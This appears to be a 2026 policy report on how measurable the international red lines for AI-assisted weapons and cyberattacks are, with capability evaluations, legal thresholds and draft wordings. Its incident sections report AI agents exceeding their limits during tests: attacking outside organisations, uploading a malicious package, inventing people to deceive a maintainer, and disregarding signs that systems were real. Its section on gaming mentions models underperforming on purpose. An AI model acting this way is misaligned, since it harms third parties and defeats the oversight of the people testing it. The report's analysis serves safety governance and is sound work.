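In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. It finished a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network attack in three of ten. These figures are rough because each is based on only ten attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

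The ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network because the model starts with access and nobody defends them. AISI writes that its evidence cannot show how well these abilities would work against defended systems, and it is now building ranges with active defences. Astra was much better than Sol at finding flaws, but on Irregular's evasion tasks it was hardly better at avoiding detection. If that pattern holds, companies with good monitoring may be safer than the headline scores suggest, while those without any are exposed to the full improvement in finding flaws.

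AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

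The estimates are becoming less useful as the models become more dangerous. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) because without that limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. On the cyber ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was probably still improving at that point. A regulator who relied on results from the lower limit would underestimate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do.

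A rating can also go out of date without a new product. In April, AISI reported significant progress on multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The version that completed both ranges was a later checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) of the same Mythos Preview, so testing only the first version would have missed this result.

### Newer models from Anthropic and Google

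Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In September 2026, the company called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest released models in cybersecurity. They matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, and Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the tests the company reported, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Outside testing of these models has been uneven. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the tests before the release of Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. The November system card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on AISI's testing, as Mowshowitz notes in his review, but it is in the alignment chapter, which covers how the model behaves rather than how well it can hack.

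Google's claims are also hard to compare with a threshold. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the company's strongest model and described its cybersecurity abilities as state-of-the-art, which is a comparison with other models. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on added harm, and a model could lead every benchmark without anyone having estimated how much harm it adds.

AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at its current size, anyone will be able to download a model with abilities like Astra's by the spring of 2027, without the filters and identity checks that OpenAI relies on. Whoever rules that a closed model has crossed a red line would then have to deal with freely available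 models with the same ability within half a year.

### When tests reached real systems

Safe laboratory tests have no real victims, so they don't measure the losses a real attack would cause. In 2026, however, several tests were unsafe, and models attacked organisations that were not part of the tests.

In the first widely discussed case, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents working on ExploitGym compromised Hugging Face's systems. People had told the agents to develop exploits for the test, but Hugging Face was not the target. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Neither the OpenAI post announcing Astra's possible Critical rating nor the one confirming it gives a figure for the damage.

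Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been instructed to attack and told that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Partly because of such disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

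AISI had an incident of its own, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported together with similar findings by a second independent tester. AISI's unusually detailed *Incident Report* describes a test that used seven models to compare two cyber ranges. The institute had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

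In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

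Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or attack outsiders, or forbidden them from doing so. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the intended limits. The error does not fully explain why agents exceeded those limits, because they also did so in runs where they had what they needed.

By these figures, about one in five runs with Mythos 5 (nine of 43) included such an action, compared with one in 35 for Sol. These rates can't be generalized because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and notes online that later agents found and used, and AISI writes that most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

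| Incident | What people told the model to do | What the model did without instructions | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Develop exploits in a test | Attacked an outside company | Compromised systems |
| Anthropic's disclosures, July to September 2026 | Attack systems in what it was told was a simulation | Carried on despite signs that the systems were real | Break-ins at outside systems and a malicious package in a public repository |
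| AISI, July 2026 | Solve a cyber range | 19 actions against outsiders | No real-world harm found |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Break into targets that people had chosen | Most of the technical work between human decisions | Stolen data from a small number of targets |

OpenAI and AISI have since tested whether Astra behaves better, with conflicting results. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. But later in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

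Both results can be true because the tests were different. OpenAI designed its traps with the Hugging Face incident in mind, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning to avoid another. In a correction to its system card, OpenAI stressed that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI's finding is a good reason not to generalize from OpenAI's zero.

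### The espionage campaign of 2025

All of these incidents began with examiners, but the best-known campaign by real attackers came earlier. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases, and Anthropic gave no estimate of the losses.

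Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The human attackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to breaking in. They had persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for a legitimate security company.

The percentage can overstate the model's autonomy. Someone who approves six decisions in an operation of several thousand steps does very little of the work, but may still determine whether the attack happens, where it goes and when it stops. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. A fully autonomous attacker would have had to catch these mistakes by itself, and Anthropic considered them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time. The models of late 2026 are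 much stronger, so the campaign is better evidence of how attackers like to use AI than of what AI can now do without them.

### Has any model crossed the Beijing cyberattack line?

The Beijing wording fits better with a test of ability, under which a system crosses the line once it could carry out a seriously costly attack by itself. A developer might prefer to read "resulting in" as requiring that a loss has actually occurred. The evidence supports different answers about whether a system has crossed the line, depending on which reading is used.

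At least one current model very probably has the ability that the red line on cyberattacks prohibits. In Irregular's tests, Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and could then reach the data on the server. It also completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once. Older models had already taken over AISI's simulated corporate network. Once an intruder fully controls a company's computers, doing serious damage takes little more skill. The intruder can delete the company's files, and a firm that loses $200,000 in sales a day would lose $2 million during ten days of repairs.

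The dispute over Astra's Critical rating matters little here because the targets do not have to be hardened. The success rate does not have to be high either. A model that gets into 30 per cent of the firms it tries, takes over 60 per cent of the networks it enters and goes undetected half the time would complete nine attacks per hundred firms, and each could cause the victim a serious loss.

It remains uncertain whether a model can link these steps together. Irregular and AISI measured different parts of an attack, sometimes with different models, and AISI's networks had no defenders. Autonomy is also partly an assumption, because a person set up the tools, access and computing budget in every test. This is not an objection if acting autonomously is taken to allow a person to set the goal.

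Examiners could largely settle whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by itself by testing it on a copy of an ordinary medium-sized company's network, with current software, backups and staff who look for intruders. They would start the model outside the network, give it only a goal, and record every human action during the run. They would agree beforehand on how much money counts as a serious loss, and a specialist in insurance claims would later estimate what the damage would have cost. They would have to run the test many times, with no connection to the real internet. AISI's plans for defended ranges already cover part of this.

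Safeguards complicate the answer only for the finished product, and AISI notes that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested. But the 2026 incidents are a good reason to judge laboratory versions too, because the attacks on outsiders came mainly from them.

The public record does not show that a model has crossed the line in the sense of causing actual harm by itself. The incidents in testing were autonomous in the way that matters, since nobody had picked the real victims, but the accounts describe break-ins and failed attempts, not serious losses. The espionage campaign may have caused "equivalent harm", but it was not clearly autonomous, because people chose the victims and approved the main steps.

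To settle this reading, an investigator would need the model's logs, to see which decisions people made, and the victim's accounts of the same attack, to see the cost of lost business, repairs and any ransom. The logs exist when an attacker uses a developer's online service, as the spies did with Claude. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators may be unable to get any logs and would have to infer from the attack's speed and style whether a person was involved. Victims also have reasons to keep their losses quiet. An autonomous attack could therefore cause a serious loss without anyone being able to prove that it was autonomous.

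## Which wording is more testable, and could the red lines be made measurable?

The developers' wording is more testable for weapons, mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI specify who receives the AI's help and OpenAI names a baseline. For cyberattacks, the scientists' wording is about as testable as OpenAI's Critical level and more testable than Google DeepMind's threshold. Governments could make both red lines measurable by agreeing on a few numbers and choosing an examiner, but the numbers would change what the lines cover.

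### Five questions about a definition

Five questions show how testable a definition is:

- **Outcome:** Can an examiner observe the ability, or a harmless stand-in for it, before release?
- **Baseline:** Does the wording state what to compare the model with? A definition that needs no comparison gets full marks.
- **Number:** Does it state how much help, how many targets or how large a loss? A named comparison, such as COVID-19, gets half marks.
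- **Agreement:** Would two competent examiners with the same evidence reach the same verdict?
- **Outside check:** Could somebody outside the company repeat the judgement, given access to the model and the published pass marks?

In the table, 2 means yes, 1 means partly and 0 means no.

| Line or threshold | Outcome | Baseline | Number | Agreement | Outside check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
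| Beijing, weapons | 1: stand-ins for biology, none for nuclear design | 0: none | 0: "substantially" | 0: "actors" and the treaty clause have several readings | 0: no pass mark | 1 |
| Beijing, cyberattacks | 2: a program can record a successful attack | 2: none needed | 0: "serious" | 1: on the break-in, not on the loss | 1: possible on a test network, but without a loss figure | 6 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | 1: stand-ins for parts of the work | 0: none | 0: "significantly" | 1: the person is clear, the amount of help is not | 1: some benchmarks, but none decides | 3 |
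| Anthropic, novel weapons | 1: long exercises with experts | 1: models of 2023, as an example | 1: COVID-19 | 1: replacing an expert is clearer than helping one | 0: expert opinion decides, without a pass mark | 4 |
| OpenAI, High, weapons | 1: stand-ins for laboratory skills | 2: tools of 2021 | 0: no number of novices | 1: the person is clear, "meaningful" is not | 1: published indicative thresholds, then judgement | 5 |
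| OpenAI, Critical, weapons | 1: stand-ins for design | 1: only in the general rules | 1: CDC Class A | 1: "comparable" leaves room for dispute | 1: published indicative thresholds, then judgement | 5 |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | 1: automation is visible, a removed bottleneck less so | 1: "existing" bottlenecks, no date | 0: none | 1: only in clear cases of automation | 1: tests possible, no pass mark | 4 |
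| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | 2: a working exploit | 2: none needed for exploits | 0: "many" | 1: on the exploit, not on "hardened" | 1: tests possible, no pass mark | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | 0: expected harm is an estimate | 2: no generative AI | 0: "severe" | 0: rests on guesses about rare attacks | 0: scenarios unpublished | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | 1: past attacks help, but added harm is a forecast | 2: no generative AI | 0: "severe" | 0: forecasts will differ | 0: no published method or pass mark | 3 |

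Anthropic has no cyber threshold to score. Google DeepMind's lower threshold for weapons would get the same score as its main one, because it doesn't put a number on "significant" harm either.

The totals weight every question equally, which is debatable. Without the baseline question, Google DeepMind's weapons threshold would fall to zero, below the Beijing weapons line. The Beijing cyberattack line and OpenAI's Critical level for cyber would still score highest, but OpenAI's Critical level for weapons would now tie with them. The clearest finding is that no definition gets full marks for its number, for agreement between examiners or for outside checks.

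### Vague words and movable thresholds

Google DeepMind's "severe scale" and Anthropic's "significantly help" are hardly more exact than the scientists' "serious" and "substantially". If one examiner thinks harm becomes severe at 100 deaths and another at 10,000, they can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold. "Significantly" can also mislead because, unlike "substantially", it has a statistical meaning. Statisticians call a result significant when chance alone would rarely produce it. A trial with about 50,000 people could detect a rise in novices' success from 20 to 21 per cent, which few would call significant help, while a small trial could miss a doubling.

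Anthropic's threshold is still easier to apply than the Beijing weapons line, because an examiner knows to recruit people with an undergraduate science degree and doesn't have to decide whether to include a government laboratory. But Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether any of its models had crossed this threshold, so describing the user is not enough to make the threshold measurable.

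Developers can also change both the definition and the test. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic treat different scores on the same virology test as notable. The advocacy groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect complained in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They were writing about AI that improves itself, but the complaint applies equally to weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody can quietly revise the Beijing lines in this way, but they aren't being applied to any release.

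The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* offers a partial remedy. It summarises a December 2025 meeting at which experts suggested that developers make tamper-proof commitments about their systems before deployment. A developer could do the same for its tests by writing the tasks and pass marks in a file and publishing only a short digital fingerprint computed from it. After the test, the developer would show the file to an auditor, who would compute the fingerprint again. If the developer had changed even one pass mark, the two fingerprints would not match. This would keep dangerous details private and stop the developer from lowering the pass marks after seeing the results, but it would not stop the developer from choosing an easy test at the start.

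Governments can keep their criteria private too. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether officials applied such a framework strictly.

### What the scientists asked for next

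At their first dialogue, in 2023, the scientists wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross red lines, both during the training of the most advanced models and before deployment. This wording appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. At the later meeting in Beijing, the signers kept the burden of proof on developers but no longer named the regulator as the judge.

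To make the red lines measurable, the IDAIS signers called for investment in red teaming (testers trying to make a system misbehave) and in automated evaluation under human oversight. They would also accept a mathematical proof, but that would first require an exact definition of what counts as help with a weapon, so experiments are the realistic option for now.

The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the evidence is weak. Suppose the weapons line prohibited any model that doubled novices' success rate. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to establish whether the models of mid-2025 crossed that line. The models would therefore stay on sale if regulators had to prove that they crossed it, but if developers had to prove that they didn't, the models would come off the market until somebody ran a larger trial.

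IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, went further by proposing early-warning thresholds, which work much like the Chinese yellow lines. A developer whose model crossed one would need a safety case with a quantitative analysis, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. None of the three developers gives an outsider that power.

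The Venice signers presented this as a way to build on voluntary policies, such as responsible scaling policies, and align them with one another. They also acknowledged that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, and asked for monitoring after release and audits by third parties with access to a developer's staff, systems and records. These measures would provide for outside checks quite well, but the numbers would still be missing because the signers did not say at what level an early warning should start.

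The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 was mainly about deception. The organisers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, summarises a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls the statement the "Shanghai Consensus". The summary refers to actions, whereas the Beijing cyberattack line concerns an ability. Actions are easier to establish after the fact, because one logged attack on a real company is enough. But they are harder to rule out in advance, because a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may behave differently when it detects that it is not being tested.

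By April 2026, when the scientists met in London, their proposals looked much more like the developers' frameworks. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signers wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds jointly. A model that reached one would be tested before deployment and its release delayed, though not necessarily permanently. This rule is conditional, but the signers wanted it in a "legal compact" rather than in voluntary commitments alone.

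For biology, they wanted leading AI countries to be able to test whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to experts as well as non-experts. They proposed tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, the graded rules for handling dangerous organisms in laboratories, so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone. Testing both groups improves on the Beijing wording, where the term "actors" would let an examiner test only the group with the smaller effect. But "meaningful" is no more exact than the Beijing wording's "substantially".

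According to Tsinghua AIR, the signers of the London text wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Two years earlier, they had asked for measurement methods before there was a real risk, but there was still no agreed figure when the risk arrived. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed system evaluations and secure infrastructure for them among its research priorities.

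### Campaigns and governments

At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, campaigners used the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that would be "clear and verifiable", with robust enforcement. They wanted the lines to build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments, so that every advanced developer would face the same thresholds. The call is only a few paragraphs long and proposes no threshold. A year later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect were still asking governments to open negotiations.

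The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was published on 21 September. In it, leaders and ministers from countries including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, a weaker consequence than a ban or a delay. The leaders did not name any thresholds, and the original signatories included nobody from the United States or China.

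The meeting that The Future Society summarised was the most detailed attempt to turn a principle into a rule. It was held as part of the Athens Roundtable and included 76 experts from 16 countries. On weapons, participants discussed forbidding AI systems to produce answers that could help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An examiner can test this by sending a model thousands of requests and reading the replies. But the rule covers only a product's answers, so a dangerous model with a good filter would pass. The proposal also sets no minimum amount of help. Basic chemistry can help a weapon maker, so a strict examiner might fail almost any useful model.

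Several participants wanted to base the weapons line on existing treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and use court rulings to extend those treaties to AI. That could avoid years of negotiation and would make the line cover nuclear weapons again. But the line would also adopt the treaties' rules about purpose and their lack of a minimum scale, which make the Beijing treaty clause so hard to test.

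The group was less helpful on cyberattacks. Participants named AI autonomously finding and exploiting zero-days as an unacceptable risk, but the red lines under that heading covered access to sensitive data and infrastructure, and hidden communication between AI systems. The report gives no figure for losses and no test of whether a model can carry out an attack.

Its most useful proposals concern verification. Participants warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical means to check them, and strongly supported mandatory evaluations by examiners independent of the industry. They also discussed a market for oversight in which governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private certifiers to test models. A developer that failed could lose its operating licence. If developers chose and paid their own certifiers, they could shop around for the most lenient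 one. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning certifiers at random.

### Laws with figures

California and New York already set numerical minimums for similar harms. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers much the same risks but sets no minimum harm.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Link to weapons | Link to cyberattacks |
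|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | An attack without meaningful human oversight |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in California | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact |

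Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of the two amounts of harm in a single incident. The law covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its cyber provision resembles the Beijing line because it applies when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". These three nouns describe the human role better than "autonomously" does, although lawyers can still argue over "meaningful". The law also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models, which gives a kind of baseline.

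The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, came close to a red line with a numerical threshold. It forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought the act's definition of harm into line with California's and removed the prohibition. Like SB 53, the amended act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

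The EU Code requires developers that sign it to define their own risk tiers in measurable terms and, in most cases, to let independent evaluators test their models. The tiers make the developer's position easier to check, but two companies can choose different tiers.

The American laws set figures for how much harm counts, but not for how likely the harm has to be. A one in a thousand chance of 60 deaths may or may not be a "material" risk. The laws also require the harm to come from a single incident, which can be ambiguous. If a model holds 1,000 firms to ransom, this could be one incident or a thousand, and the losses might exceed a billion dollars only if it is one. Because the laws count damage to property or its loss, sales that a firm misses while its computers are down may not count.

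### An illustrative wording

The two drafts below are illustrations of what a measurable red line might look like. No government or group of scientists has proposed them.

> **Weapons.** A developer may release an AI system or continue training it only if an independent trial has shown with 95 per cent confidence that the system, with its safeguards removed, neither raises the success rate of people with a science degree by 10 percentage points or more nor halves the time an expert team needs. The trial uses agreed, harmless tasks that stand in for designing, making or releasing a biological or chemical weapon able to kill more than 50 people. The comparison groups have all current tools except generative AI.

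> **Cyberattacks.** No developer may release or continue to train an AI system unless an independent trial has shown with 95 per cent confidence that the system, without its safeguards, succeeds in fewer than one in 100 attempts to cause serious harm. Serious harm means a loss of one million dollars to one organisation, including lost business and repairs, or 24 hours without emergency care at a hospital. In the trial, the system attacks an isolated copy of a defended network, and people give it only a goal.

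The figure of 50 deaths comes from California, the science degree from Anthropic and the baseline from Google DeepMind. The condition about expert teams is there so that the drafts still cover faster work, as the Beijing red line does. The burden of proof follows the Beijing statement, and the independent trial follows the later statements. Both drafts treat the red lines as limits on what a model is capable of, so a dangerous model would still cross them even if it had good filters.

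Each draft would score about nine out of ten on the five questions. The weapons draft loses a point because harmless tasks are still only stand-ins for weapons work, and the cyberattack draft loses one because examiners may estimate the cost of the same damage differently.

The trials would be expensive but feasible. If 10 per cent of novices succeed without AI and the model has no effect, a trial with about 220 people has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points. If the model adds five points, the same chance requires almost 1,100 people, about seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had. To show that a system's cyberattacks succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, a developer would need 299 independent attempts, all of them failures. A system with a 1 per cent success rate would fail all 299 just under 5 per cent of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). Even if all 122 runs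 in the AISI exercise had failed, they could only have shown a success rate below about 2.4 per cent.

The choice between measuring a rise in percentage points and as a ratio matters as much as the limit itself. By a rough calculation, the results of Hong and colleagues rule out a rise of more than about six percentage points in the share of novices who completed the core tasks. The models of mid-2025 would therefore have met the 10-point limit in the weapons draft, although the same data could not rule out a doubling of that share. The limit may also be too generous. If a million people have a suitable background, a model that adds nine points would pass even though it would enable 90,000 more of them to complete the tasks.

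The drafts also omit some of what the scientists wanted to prohibit. The weapons draft leaves out the treaty clause, most help to governments, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which no public trial could test for safely. The cyberattack draft would miss a system that stole $400 from each of 20,000 people and, like the original, does not cover help to a human attacker. A higher loss threshold would miss far more. If the draft used California's threshold of a billion dollars, a test on a copy of one medium-sized company's network could hardly ever show that a system had crossed the line.

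Each of these numbers is a political choice as well as a technical one. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University, suggests that scientists can work out which evidence to require and how to check a system without exposing its weights or trade secrets. But Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to take politics out of where the red lines go. A country with many poorly defended companies might want a lower loss figure than a country that sells AI models.

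### Would precise lines invite gaming and go out of date?

The main objection to numbers is that developers would game them. A company could train its model to do badly on the agreed tasks but keep related abilities, or release a series of models that each add nine points. A capable model might also underperform on purpose, as Astra could. Even if nobody games a test, it becomes outdated as methods of attack change. Experts at the Athens Roundtable noted that any limit on a gradual process such as self-improvement looks arbitrary. In discussing manipulation, several argued that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" could mean that nobody ever deals with some harms.

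Vague lines can also be gamed, and with less effort. A company facing a ban on "substantial" help can argue that the help was not substantial, without retraining anything. The worry about evidence is strongest when regulators have to supply it. Under the Beijing statement, missing evidence would count against the developer, who would no longer benefit from delay. Examiners could also keep some tasks secret, replace them regularly, and use a fixed comparison group without generative AI, which would reveal the combined effect of a series of small increases in capability.

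The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a rule can be both broad and precise. It bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, even if the chemical is new or missing from the convention's lists. Those lists name particular chemicals for declaration and inspection, and member states can change them through a simplified procedure. An agreement on AI could likewise keep the scientists' sentence as the general rule and put the tasks, pass marks and loss figures in an annex. A model that failed the annex test would cross the red line, and a model that passed could still cross it if other evidence was strong enough.

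That arrangement would need a much faster procedure than the convention's. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, member states agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow about fiftyfold in that time. The body in charge of the annex would have to revise its tests every few months, probably without waiting for every government to agree.
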